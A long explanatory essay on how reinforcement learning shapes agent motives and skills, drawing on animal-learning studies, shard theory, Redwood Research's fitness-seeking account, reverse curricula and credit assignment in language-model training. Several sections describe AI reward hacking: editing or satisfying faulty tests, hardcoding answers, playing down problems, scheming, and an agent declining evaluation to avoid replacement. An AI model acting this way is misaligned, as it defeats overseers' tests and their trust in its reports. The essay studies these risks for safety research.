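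If an adult now holds up a lollipop whenever the baby cries but never hands it over, chaining predicts that the sight of the lollipop will keep strengthening the crying until that sight loses its value. Under Udell's rule, the crying gets no credit without the sugar. The finding that rats learned to press a new lever for only a light and a tone supports chaining here, though extending it from rats to babies is only an inference.

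*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points out that shards can also form through conditioned reinforcement. If an actor-critic's value estimates are wrong, the agent can acquire a drive toward something that never led to reward. The same essay compares the actions an agent learns to a forest, where the trunks are actions that lead directly to reward and the branches are actions that lead to states nearer the trunk. Such an agent does what is locally sensible without considering the final outcome, and it may come to pursue for its own sake what was once only a means to reward. The rat in the test chamber could pull its cord in the same way.

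### Reinforcing thoughts

Shard theory goes beyond the behavior chain by holding that reinforcement acts on what the brain was computing, regardless of what an observer would have seen. A commenter on *An ML interpretation of shard theory* gives the example of someone who touches a hot stove while somehow convinced that they are trying to ride a bike. The pain would make them avoid bikes, not stoves.

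Another commenter objects that not all behaviorists ignore mental states, and quotes *Don't Shoot the Dog*, a manual on training with reinforcement. It describes a mare whose trainer clicked and then gave her grain when she pricked her ears. The mare had evidently worked out that her ears mattered. She turned one forward and one back, swapped them, flopped both sideways, and finally pointed both forward. Trainers at Sea Life Park rewarded dolphins for doing anything new, and the dolphins began to invent behaviors. The mare and the dolphins seem to have learned something more general than a response to a stimulus.

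For language models, the extension is partly literal, because GRPO reinforces their written reasoning along with the rest of their output. Reward can therefore strengthen a thought such as "the test expects 42" as an action. The model's unwritten computations also change, because they produce the reasoning tokens.

Udell predicts that simple agents will pick up many proxies at once, because any proxy the agent can represent gains strength if pursuing it brings a little more reinforcement. The coding agent might acquire drives toward passing tests, short edits and confident summaries, though it is only an inference that these would be separate drives.

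### Problems for shard theory

*Disentangling Shard Theory* reports that it is difficult to derive falsifiable predictions from shard theory. If an agent does something useless just before a reward, the reward will probably strengthen that action too. But shards are defined as computations that were useful for getting reward, so the theory doesn't cover the useless action. The essay concludes that shard theory is better as a way of thinking about training than as a theory, and notes that Turner himself has said calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

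Defenders reply that the theory does rule some things out. People in experiments have followed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, which makes sense if similar authority figures were present when they learned to defer. The theory would have trouble explaining people who became unusually obedient around something that played no part in that learning, such as a small dog.

It is also unclear whether a network contains anything as separate as a shard. *An ML interpretation* takes the claim to mean that training builds loosely connected subnetworks, each promoting its own behavior. The alternative is one large circuit in which every reward slightly changes everything. The essay describes mixed evidence. Features in an image-recognition network were tightly intertwined, but researchers had isolated some fairly independent circuits in language models. The essay reports almost no known studies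 of large networks trained with policy gradients.

The most serious objection to Turner's argument is that a policy gradient can itself produce an agent that tracks reward. One answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a game with two levers, where only the left lever gives reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose left when trained with REINFORCE. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network keeps choosing left.

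Suppose REINFORCE trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, to choose between two levers whose payoffs switch from time to time. The network receives its past rewards as input. After training, its parameters stay fixed, but when the payoffs switch again, it still changes levers after perhaps five wrong choices.

Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A failure on the lever that was good is then four times as likely if the levers have switched. If the odds of a switch start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, and make a switch slightly more likely than not. An agent that calculated this would change levers after the fifth failure. REINFORCE can train a network to behave as if it calculated these odds, although the algorithm itself does not calculate them.

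The example shows that the training method alone does not determine whether an agent tracks reward, but it is weaker evidence that agents come to *want* reward. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and this game has no task apart from the reward. According to the answer, a one-line rule that switches after enough failures could also replace the network. The recurrent network observes its rewards, whereas the coding agent usually observes only test results.

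Turner has since retracted part of the argument. In 2022, he thought an untrained agent was no more likely to begin with thoughts about reward than about the color of the walls. In 2025, he wrote that he had overlooked language models, which learn from text before reward training and so can already think about reward when it begins. He added that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts.

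### Aiming at success in training

*What goals will AIs have?* lists the pursuit of reward, or of a high score, as a separate hypothesis from the pursuit of proxies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a detailed version of it in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), describing agents that aim at whatever gets them selected by training. Their target could be the literal reward variable, the score a grader would give, or doing well by the training criteria.

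Mallen gives two reasons to expect such agents. First, a single goal that applies to every task gets reinforced on every task, whereas a drive toward short edits gets reinforced only when the agent edits. Second, the goal requires no extra reasoning. A *schemer*, an agent that seeks reward only to gain power for some later purpose, would have to maintain a link between seeking reward and that purpose. Training never uses this link, so it might weaken.

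Faulty graders add to the pressure toward fitness-seeking. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at a task in which one test requires the wrong output. In seven attempts, it repairs the program correctly and fails. In the eighth, it works out what output the test requires, produces it and passes. GRPO then strengthens the eighth attempt and penalizes the seven correct repairs. The habit of working out what the grader checks could spread to tasks with sound tests, where it does little to reduce the agent's reward. But the update would also strengthen a narrower habit of copying the expected output, which Redwood Research classes as ordinary reward hacking rather than fitness-seeking.

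Fitness-seekers could differ in what they count as success:

- *Reward on the episode.* An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, so it need not be a whole conversation. If the coding agent later gets a separate reward for finding mistakes in its own work, the review is a new episode, and an agent of this kind would have no reason to hide its earlier cheating.
- *Return on the action.* Here each action serves only the return that will reinforce that action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models, this leads to the same behavior as seeking reward on the episode.
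- *Influence in deployment.* Such an agent wants to be the one that people use, and would give up reward to stay in use.

The first two motives diverge if the trainer credits actions separately. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1. A readable edit passes 70% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.3 for that edit alone, while a messier edit passes 90% of the time and earns no bonus. An agent that seeks return on the action would write the readable edit, because its expected return is 1.0 rather than 0.9, but an agent that cares only about the reward all its actions share would write the messier one. PPO's limit on policy changes may also make these motives diverge, because a higher return brings no further reinforcement once the policy has changed beyond that limit.

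### Doubts about fitness-seeking

Turner replies to the selection argument that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal. The analogy is limited because evolution acts on genes over many generations, while reward training changes the network that acts. Critics of Turner's essay also argue that human brains involve much more than reinforcement learning, so human motives are weak evidence about trained agents. They add that proxies keep their advantage only while they match the reward almost perfectly. If an agent can nearly always do a little better by considering what the grader wants, training will keep pushing it to do so.

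Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. One way to reduce the pressure toward fitness-seeking is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt openly asks for the exploit, so that a model that only follows instructions also gets full reward. The account also leaves out what agents might conclude by reflecting on their own goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges this omission in the theory behind the account.

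It is also hard to predict what a reward-seeker would do in ordinary use, when no reward is coming. It might act as if it were still in training, or it might act on other motives. This uncertainty makes the theory about as hard to refute as shard theory.

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen writes that current models routinely hardcode answers to tests, train on test data and play down problems. He considers this misbehavior still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. A collection of proxy goals could produce the same behavior, so it isn't evidence for his account over Turner's.

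A contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026) thinks that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but may fail for smarter ones. A smarter network might represent reward itself, as well as the things that usually come with it, and then pursue reward. The contributor offers no experiment to support this forecast.

### Why the algorithm matters

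Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that the learning algorithm of a future *model-based* actor-critic agent would draw the agent toward reward. Such an agent learns how the world works and uses this knowledge to compare plans before acting. A second process, TD learning or something like it, keeps adjusting what the agent wants so that its desires predict reward more accurately.

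If human approval is part of the reward, a more accurate prediction of reward also covers cases where the agent obtains approval by force. The agent could consider using force without ever having tried it. REINFORCE, by contrast, can strengthen only what an agent has done, although the result may generalize to new situations.

Byrnes's agent keeps updating its conditioned reinforcers. If passing tests stopped leading to reward, its critic would lower the value of passing tests. An agent trained with GRPO and then frozen would not be corrected this way.

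Byrnes also describes how an agent might avoid coming to pursue reward. He has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an agent that understood its own training could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. This could protect bad goals as well as good ones. Byrnes expects agents with plans for the distant future to resist such changes by default, though not inevitably, since people often welcome the way their desires change with age.

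His argument concerns a kind of system that nobody has built yet, so it doesn't automatically apply to language models trained with GRPO. But the two-lever game shows that a network can learn during training to adjust to reward on its own, so it is risky to assume that these models contain nothing similar.

### When passing tests no longer earns reward

An agent that pursues a proxy goal should behave differently from one that seeks reward when the proxy and the reward favor different actions. The table assumes that the coding agent has a single motive, understands its situation and believes what its developers tell it. In the last column, the developers truthfully offer the agent control over its own training in a sealed-off environment. Redwood Research calls this an *honest test*.

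| Agent pursues | A faulty test rejects the correct fix | The grader now scores only readability | An honest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working code | Submits the correct fix | Still fixes the bug | Has no use for the offer |
| Passing tests | Satisfies the faulty test | Still makes the tests pass | Has no use for the offer |
| Reward on the episode | Satisfies the faulty test | Writes readable code, working or not | Sets its reward to the maximum |
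| Influence in deployment | Satisfies the test if that keeps it in use | Writes readable code if that keeps it in use | Declines, to avoid being replaced |

A faulty test can reveal that the agent isn't pursuing working code, but it can't show whether the agent is pursuing passed tests or reward. Changing what the grader scores, for example from passed tests to readability, can show this, but only if the agent isn't trained further. With further training, even an agent with only proxy goals would gradually learn to write readable code.

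These predictions are so far only inferences from the two theories, but researchers have tested related ones. They separated a familiar goal from reward, using devaluation tests in rats and the video game CoinRun in artificial agents. In other experiments, they gave language models different information about a grader.

A real agent may have several of these motives at once. Turner expects capable agents to care about reward somewhat, but less than about other things, and Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to have other motives too. Some agents might give weight to reward only to the extent that they think they are in training. The same coding agent could then write code to satisfy the grader during a test but fix the bug for a customer. An experimenter would therefore have to vary both what the grader scores and whether the agent believes it is in training.

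## How a long sequence is found in the first place

Both the theories of what an agent pursues and the earlier learning rules start with an agent that has already earned reward. In the worked examples, the coding agent happened to find the right file, repair it and run the tests. If an agent never succeeds, a learning rule has no success to credit.

### What chance can find

Enquist and colleagues calculate how long an animal needs to learn a sequence of l steps if it has m actions to choose from at each step and every mistake sends it back to the beginning. An animal that chooses at random gets the whole sequence right about once in mˡ attempts. With ten actions to choose from, a four-step sequence takes about 10,000 attempts and a six-step sequence about a million.

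None of the learning methods described so far shortens this search, because none of them can favor the correct steps before the first success. What does shorten it is a better place to start. In the table, a is the number of rewarded trials the animal needs to learn one action:

| Where attempts begin | Learning time | Going from four steps to eight, with ten actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always at the first step | a × mˡ | 10,000 times as long |
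| At a random step | Proportional to l(l + 1) | 3.6 times as long |
| At the last step not yet learned | a × l × m | Twice as long |
| At the first step, with a trainer who rewards each new step | a × l × m | Twice as long |

The formula is linear because an animal that starts at the last unlearned step has only one action to discover. It picks the right action about once in m tries, needs to do so a times, and repeats this for each of the l steps. With ten actions, four steps and a = 1, it needs 40 attempts, compared with on the order of 100 from random starting points.

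### Lucky starts and cheap mistakes

Some animals get to start partway through a sequence without a trainer's help. A squirrel sometimes finds a hazelnut with a broken shell, so it can learn to pry out the kernel before it can crack a whole nut. Such starts can help even when they are uncommon. Suppose an animal has to pick the right one of ten actions at each of four steps. If one attempt in ten begins at a random step, it succeeds by chance about once in 350 attempts instead of once in 10,000.

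In 1992, Aisner and Terkel tested how the starting point affects black rats learning to strip pine cones. Rats given only closed cones couldn't strip them after three months. Some rats learned when the experimenters gave them partly opened cones with exposed seeds, but only young rats whose mothers could strip cones learned consistently. Young rats raised by foster mothers that could strip cones learned too, so inheritance doesn't explain the difference. The starting point matters a great deal, though a better one would also help learning rules other than chaining.

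How far a mistake sets the learner back also matters. A chimpanzee whose nut rolls off the anvil can often just put it back. Young chimpanzees try about 40 different behaviors on nuts and stones, which makes about 100 million possible sequences of five behaviors. Yet the simulated chimpanzee described earlier became proficient in about 1,500 attempts, partly because three out of four mistakes left it at the same step in the sequence.

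Enquist and colleagues estimate that an animal with m actions to choose from needs m × l(l + 1)/2 time steps to learn a sequence of l steps, if a mistake takes up time but doesn't send the animal back to the start. On the first pass, the animal needs about m tries at each of the l steps, but one-step chaining strengthens only the last step. On the second pass, it has to rediscover the other l − 1 steps, and so on. With ten actions and three steps, learning takes 60 time steps, compared with 1,000 complete attempts if every mistake sends the animal back to the start.

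The coding agent can make minor mistakes of this kind while it searches, since opening the wrong file wastes a turn but doesn't ruin the task. A bad edit that it doesn't notice does more harm. Applying the formula to a language model's learning time is only an inference, because the model doesn't start by choosing at random.

### Teaching the last step first, or the first step first

Animal trainers can arrange the helpful starts themselves. In *backward chaining*, a technique that shares its name with the learning process, the trainer teaches the last step first. The trainer would switch on the light and let the rat press the lever for food. Once the rat pressed reliably, the trainer would leave the light off, so that the rat had to pull the cord first. In *forward chaining*, the trainer would first give food for pulling the cord, and later only for pulling the cord and then pressing the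 lever.

With both techniques, the animal learns one new step at a time, so both have the same linear formula. Success with backward training is not evidence that animals naturally learn backward, because the trainer chose the order. A program that learns by REINFORCE would also succeed sooner if it started one step from the reward.

Enquist and colleagues compare the formula with data from macaques and pigeons that learned by forward chaining to press keys in a fixed order. The number of attempts the animals needed rose roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence, as the formula predicts. In one of the pigeon studies, though, only five of seven birds mastered four steps. The proportional increase is weak evidence for conditioned reinforcement, because any learner that kept its earlier steps while adding new ones would show a similar pattern.

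Animals can learn arbitrary sequences without backward chaining, as the macaques and pigeons did. So did the rats in Bailey (2009), *Mechanisms and Performance Measures in Mastery-Based Incremental Repeated Acquisition*, one of the few direct comparisons of the two techniques in animals. These results contradict Dewey's statement in an online psychology textbook that backward chaining is the only way to teach animals such sequences.

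Five rats learned by each technique to press three levers in sequences such as left, right, back, right. Some sessions used the same sequence every time, and others used a new one. The sequence began each session as a single press and grew by one press after a run of correct responses. A wrong press darkened the chamber for two seconds and sent the rat back to the start of the sequence. Bailey measured progress by the average length of the sequences that earned food.

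The two groups progressed equally well at first. They differed in the next phase, when Bailey tested the rats with various doses of the stimulant d-amphetamine. The backward-trained rats did better on new sequences that never required the same lever twice in a row. On new sequences that did include a repeat, low doses helped the backward-trained rats but not the forward-trained ones. Bailey suggests that the drug makes animals repeat themselves, which those sequences required.

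This is modest support for backward training, because the groups were small and the advantage appeared only in the drug phase. Three levers also allow only 81 four-press sequences, so a rat had much less to gain from a good starting point than a chimpanzee with a nut.

Bailey also describes an older experiment relevant to the light in the rat's chamber. In 1968, Boren and Devine taught three rhesus monkeys a new four-press sequence in each session. In one condition, lights marked each step, and in the other, all the lights stayed on. The marker lights did not significantly reduce errors, so a distinct external signal between steps was not essential. The monkeys may instead have used their own last press as a cue, as Gomes-Ng and colleagues' pigeons did.

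### Whether backward training is better for people

Experimenters have compared the techniques more often in people. Dewey describes a 1965 study by Cox and Boren. Slocum and Tiger (2011), in *An Assessment of the Efficiency of and Child Preference*, review later studies by Weiss, by Walls and colleagues, and by Hur and Osborne, and report their own.

| Researchers | Learners | Task | Faster technique |
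| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cox and Boren | Army technicians | 72 actions to prepare a missile | Neither |
| Weiss | College students | Six-press button sequences | Forward |
| Walls and colleagues | 22 people with intellectual disabilities | Assembling a bicycle brake, a meat grinder and a carburetor | Neither |
| Hur and Osborne | Children with intellectual disabilities | 18 steps to make a corsage | Neither |
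| Slocum and Tiger | Four children at a special school | "Dances" of 3 to 18 movements | Neither consistently |

Slocum and Tiger tested whether one technique suited each child better. They taught every child pairs of equally long dances, one dance with each technique, and physically guided the child through the steps not yet taught. No child consistently learned faster with one technique, and a child's results on short dances didn't predict their results on long ones. The children preferred either technique to no help, but had no preference between the two.

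Other comparisons gave different results. *Ordering Behavior*, whose experiments included college students, found forward training more effective. It suggests that this is because each response earns its own reinforcement as the student learns it, and because people are used to learning verbal material in that order. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a similar disagreement about worked examples in which students fill in missing steps. According to one group of researchers, leaving out the last step first takes less time, but another group found that novices learned most when the first step was left for them to solve. Schneider (2021), in *Forward Chaining, Backward Chaining and Whole Task Practice in Motor Sequence Learning*, notes that earlier research produced no general rule for choosing a method.

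Backward training can still work better than practicing the whole task. In 1987, Wightman and Sistrunk taught people to land on an aircraft carrier by having them start 2,000 feet from touchdown, then 4,000 feet, then 6,000. These trainees landed better than people who had spent the same amount of training on the full approach. But the second group's task wasn't divided into steps, so the study doesn't show that the backward order was responsible.

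Backward training is not generally better for people, and the evidence from animals is too thin to settle the question. This is compatible with chaining, because the formulas give both techniques the same learning time. Studies of people are also a poor test of how a sequence is found, because an instructor can tell people what to do.

### Starting a machine near the end

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the machine version of backward training a *reverse curriculum*. The trainer needs a record of one successful run, called a demonstration. The program starts near the end of that run and has to finish the task. As it improves, the trainer moves the starting point back toward the beginning. Salimans and Chen used this method in 2018, and it is still in use for robots.

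*Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) gives each demonstration its own starting point, because two demonstrations may solve the same task in different ways. The starting point moves back only after a fixed number of successes in a row.

*DiscoDemo* (2026) applies the same idea to 20 demonstrations at once, with about 100 copies of the simulated environment for each. About half of the runs start at the earliest point the program is currently working on, about a quarter start one step later, and so on. The earliest point moves back when the program has succeeded in nine of its last ten runs from there. Once the program can complete half of the demonstrations from their first step, the rest of its training uses ordinary starting positions.

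For language models, the method is simpler in one respect, because a trainer can restart a written solution partway through by putting its first part in the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts the model near the end of a correct solution and moves the start back in stages until the model sees only the question. A solution may contain many tokens, so the method uses only a limited number of starting points. A coding agent would be harder to restart, since the trainer would have to restore the project's files as well as the text.

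Suppose the coding agent's task takes 64 turns, about the length in the software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, and the agent gets each turn right 90% of the time. If one wrong turn ruins the run, the agent succeeds from the beginning in 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.12%, of its attempts, and a group of eight attempts would almost always contain no success. If it starts seven turns from the end, it succeeds about 48% of the time. Nearly every group of eight then contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn.

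*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) keeps language-model agents close to such a point. It starts them near the end of a successful run and moves the start back by a fixed number of steps each time they become reliable enough. If that number is five, a 30-step run would need about six starting points. A second stage then trains the agents from situations they reach in their own attempts, which may not occur in any demonstration. The coding agent would need this stage to learn what to do after opening a wrong file, because clean demonstrations don't include that mistake.

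Reverse curricula teach the last step first, as backward chaining does, but they don't need a conditioned reinforcer. In the 2024 method for language models, the policy gradient uses only the final outcome. An earlier step improves because the model can already do the later ones, so it gets the reward often enough to strengthen the earlier step. The success of a reverse curriculum is therefore evidence that a good starting point helps, but it isn't evidence that value spreads backward inside the model.

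Forward training also has a counterpart in machine learning. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards a model for getting part of the way along a reference solution, even if it never reaches the answer.

### Imitation and pretraining

A learner can also avoid the search by copying another that already knows the sequence. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) shows how this could work without any special ability to imitate. It mentions the birds in England that learned to drink from milk bottles, which meant recognizing a bottle, approaching it, piercing the foil cap and drinking the cream.

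In one account, a young animal already tends to respond in certain ways to the presence or actions of others. These responses can carry it through a sequence that it would rarely have found alone. When it reaches the reward, the stimuli along the way gain value by chaining, and the animal can later perform the sequence by itself. The company of others makes the reward easier to reach, as a favorable starting point does. This is a model, not an experiment, and it can't explain how an animal could copy an unfamiliar sequence after only watching it. Researchers disagree about whether animals do this.

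Genetic predispositions also shorten the search by narrowing what an animal tries. A hungry squirrel with a nut mostly bites, rotates and pries, and rarely tries anything else. Halving the number of actions it tries cuts the number of possible three-step sequences to an eighth.

Language models have an even larger head start. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote, which can include worked solutions and repairs to programs. Developers often then use *supervised fine-tuning* to teach it to reproduce good answers. Both methods train the model to imitate text by correcting its prediction of each token, so it doesn't have to succeed by chance first, and it doesn't matter how far a step is from any reward.

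Small errors still add up over a long task, as these figures for the 64-turn task show:

| Chance of getting each turn right | Chance of completing the task | Chance that a group of eight includes a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 3.8% | 26% |
| 99% | 53% | 99.7% |

With a 50% chance of getting each turn right, the agent would succeed about once in 18 quintillion attempts. Imitation therefore only has to make complete successes common enough for a trainer to find some. Reinforcement learning can then take over, even if the agent is not yet good at the task.

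From then on, the agent already produces whole runs that work, and the policy gradient makes them more frequent, so the agent doesn't need to build its sequence link by link. The backward order that chaining predicts may therefore never appear, though this is only an inference from how the training works. To test it, experimenters would have to track each step's success rate during training, starting with a model equally good at every step.

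### New skills or old ones made reliable

If reinforcement learning only selects among runs that a model can already produce, it makes existing skills more reliable without adding new ones. It might instead combine existing skills into something the model could not do before. For example, if the coding agent can search for files and edit them but has never done both in one run, training that joined the two would create a new skill in this sense.

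One way to tell whether training produced a new sequence or made an existing one more frequent is to give the original model many attempts. An agent that gets 90% of its turns right completes the 64-turn task about once in 850 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would probably include a success. Raising that agent's success rate to 50% would be an enormous practical improvement, but training would have had a successful run to build on. If the original model never succeeded however often it tried, the case that training had produced a new sequence would be stronger.

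In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues tried several reinforcement learning methods on reasoning problems, including starting the model partway through a solution. They found that models did not discover solutions beyond the range of the fine-tuned model they began with. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a different result. Its method reveals part of the correct solution and adapts how much it reveals. This taught models to complete problems that neither supervised fine-tuning nor ordinary reinforcement learning could solve even partially.

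This result supports the prediction that a good starting point can make an otherwise unlearnable sequence learnable, at least for language models. It is also evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could already do. But the revealed solutions gave the models information they wouldn't have in ordinary training, so the result doesn't show that a model searching alone would have combined its skills in the same way.

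Policy gradient training is unlikely to discover a long sequence when complete runs almost never succeed. As the result about the weakest step showed, the expected improvement at every step is proportional to the chance of completing the whole task, so a model with a tiny chance of success improves very slowly, even at the hardest step. Success on easier tasks can raise that chance if the skills carry over, which is one reason trainers mix tasks of different difficulty.

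Easy rewards can also make it harder to learn a long sequence. Enquist and colleagues describe a young predator that can hunt small prey with a single action or large prey with a long sequence. It may start with no preference, but it gets rewards from small prey far more often, so it increasingly hunts small prey and gets less practice at the long sequence.

The coding agent faces a similar choice if it can pass the tests by editing them. Suppose it does this in 1% of its attempts. On an easy bug that it repairs properly in 20% of attempts, nearly all of its successes are honest repairs. On a hard bug that it repairs properly in only 0.1% of attempts, ten out of eleven successes come from editing the tests, so training mainly strengthens that habit. Hard tasks may therefore teach more cheating, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic. If they do, a reverse curriculum could reduce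 the cheating by making honest success more common from the start.

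## Whether giving every step the same credit changes what is learned

Once an agent succeeds some of the time, GRPO can strengthen the actions in its successful attempts, but it gives a pointless edit in such an attempt the same advantage as the edit that fixed the bug. Even a single turn can contain both a correct action and a mistake. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must remove a song from every playlist. In one turn, it deletes the song from one playlist but loses track of another it had already seen. If the attempt fails, GRPO weakens the correct deletion along with the oversight.

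Failed attempts can contain a lot of useful work. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on several kinds of long task to see what GRPO has to work with early in training. The model failed 96.5% of its attempts. Human annotators and a stronger language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in those failures carried a useful signal, including some that were merely valid. GRPO would have ignored most of these actions rather than penalized them, because 85.6% of the groups contained no successful attempt, so every attempt in them got an advantage of 0.

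### Skinner's superstitious pigeons

In 1948, Skinner reported an experiment in which he fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Each bird was alone in a cage, and a food hopper swung within reach for a few seconds at a time. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One turned counterclockwise between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

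Skinner thought that the food strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing when the food arrived. The bird then repeated that behavior more often, so it was more likely to be doing it when the next food came. Skinner called the result superstition.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did throughout the wait. The birds did various things early in the wait, but most pecked when food was nearly due. In the first sessions, they usually had their heads in the food opening when food came, but pecking later replaced this. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened the head position instead. In 1985, William Timberlake and Gary Lucas found that their pigeons mostly stepped and pecked along the wall with the hopper. They argued that food delivered at regular intervals brings out the ways pigeons normally look for food.

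An odd habit doesn't prove accidental reinforcement, because the learner may already have had the tendency. Language models, too, bring many habits from pretraining. To show that a model has learned a superstition, an experimenter has to show that reinforcement learning made a particular step more common and that the step does nothing useful.

GRPO would learn nothing from Skinner's procedure, because every attempt would earn the same reward. REINFORCE without a baseline is closer to Skinner's explanation, because it strengthens whatever the agent did before each reward and can settle on one action by chance.

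### Why most of the error cancels

Suppose the coding agent has a 50% chance of listing the project's files a second time in each attempt, and that this has no effect on success. In a group of eight attempts with four successes, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The extra listing is equally likely in successes and failures, so its credit averages 0 over many groups. But the credits cancel exactly in only 27% of groups. In the rest, the extra listing receives net positive or negative credit by chance.

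Reading the failing test is different if it raises the agent's chance of success from 40% to 60%. If the agent does this in half of its attempts, the step gains about 0.74 per group on average. The chance error is typically about 1.4 per group, but errors in opposite directions offset each other, so it grows only with the square root of the number of groups:

| Groups of eight | Average credit for reading the test | Typical chance error |
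| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 74 | 14 |

The useful step is hard to tell from the useless one after one group, but the difference is obvious after a hundred, as long as the agent keeps taking each step about half the time.

### When the error survives

That condition fails if a useless step becomes very common by chance early on. Later groups then contain few attempts without the step to compare against. The step also does no harm, so nothing pushes the agent back toward its original behavior.

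A similar problem affects useless steps that nearly always accompany success. Suppose an agent writes a plan 95% of the time before a repair that it would have got right anyway. With an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 1, each success with the plan raises the plan's score by 0.05 and each success without it lowers the score by 0.95, so nineteen increases exactly cancel one decrease. But if a group has four such successes, there is an 81% chance that all four include the plan, so most groups strengthen the habit and only a few weaken it.

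The limit on probability changes that GRPO takes from PPO can weaken the correction further. With a 20% limit, an attempt without the plan stops having an effect once the probability of skipping the plan has risen from 5% to 6%. Increases in the probability of writing the plan never reach the limit, because 20% above 95% is more than 100%.

Some superfluous steps result from what the trainer rewards, not from how the algorithm divides the credit. If reward depends only on the final result, an agent earns as much in 20 turns as in ten, so a redundant turn doesn't lower its reward on average. Even an accurate critic wouldn't discourage the redundant turn, because the value of the situation is the same before and after it. A discount of 0.95 per turn would discourage it, since ten extra turns would cut a reward of 1 to 0.60.

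### Needless tool calls

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to deliberately training a superstition into a model. They used GRPO to train a model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 math problems, where it doesn't. In one version, they put a line resembling a web-index label before every factual question. The label carried no information about whether a search was necessary.

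They then added the label to a set of grade-school math problems. The model searched on 40.1% of the problems with the label and 0.9% without it. A model trained without labels searched on 1.5% of the labeled problems. The needless searches hardly affected accuracy, which was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a reward for correct answers would have done little to discourage them.

The habit formed only around a tool that the model had learned to use well. During training, the model improved on the factual questions but hardly at all on the math problems, and labels suggesting Python code produced no comparable habit when placed on the math problems. When Yang and colleagues put the code labels on the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The effect was therefore large only when the label suggested searching, much as pigeons connect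 some behaviors with food more readily than others.

This is good evidence that reward training can attach an action to an irrelevant cue, but it isn't quite what Skinner described. Searching did help whenever the label appeared in training, so the label worked like a discriminative stimulus that later appeared where searching was unnecessary. A critic would probably have learned the same association. The habit disappeared when training added a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that another model judged unnecessary. This shows that changing the reward works, but not that uniform credit caused the habit.

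In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied needless tool calls without planting a cue. On math problems that models could usually solve unaided, models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools made 1.42 calls per problem, compared with 0.86 for ordinary open models. These were different models, so training may not explain the whole gap. Zeng and colleagues got stronger evidence by rewarding efficiency as well as correct answers. Tool-calling turns then fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy, so most of the calls had evidently been unnecessary.

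Outcome-only training doesn't always have this effect. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accurate answers about images kept making about one tool call per question. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that when models could crop and zoom into images, outcome-only training mainly reduced the harm from their tool calls.

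### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

Written reasoning can be unnecessary too. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a model's reasoning off at successive points and making the model answer immediately. If the model's final answer is already as likely near the beginning as it is after the full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning has little effect on that answer.

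Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answers. On 19 of them, the reasoning mattered less after training than before. On a task about transforming grids of numbers, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

They then trained copies of the model to answer without reasoning. These copies did about as well as models that reasoned on the tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher on average.

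Accidental reinforcement doesn't explain all of this. If the reasoning mattered little on a task before training, it tended to matter little afterward, so the habit partly predated training, as pecking did in the pigeons.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes how useless reasoning could survive training. Early on, a line of reasoning accompanies good answers, so reward strengthens it. The model later learns to produce the answer directly, but nothing removes the reasoning, which remains like a vestigial organ. The paper tests this on a model that had learned to approve or deny loans according to a hidden bias. The model's decisions followed the bias 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When the experimenters forced it to decide immediately, the figure was 73.6% with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

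The model could therefore make many of these decisions without reasoning. The essay attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format, but that is a conjecture, and the reasoning may still have helped. The test also doesn't show that the reasoning was ever useful, although comparing it to a vestigial organ implies that it once was.

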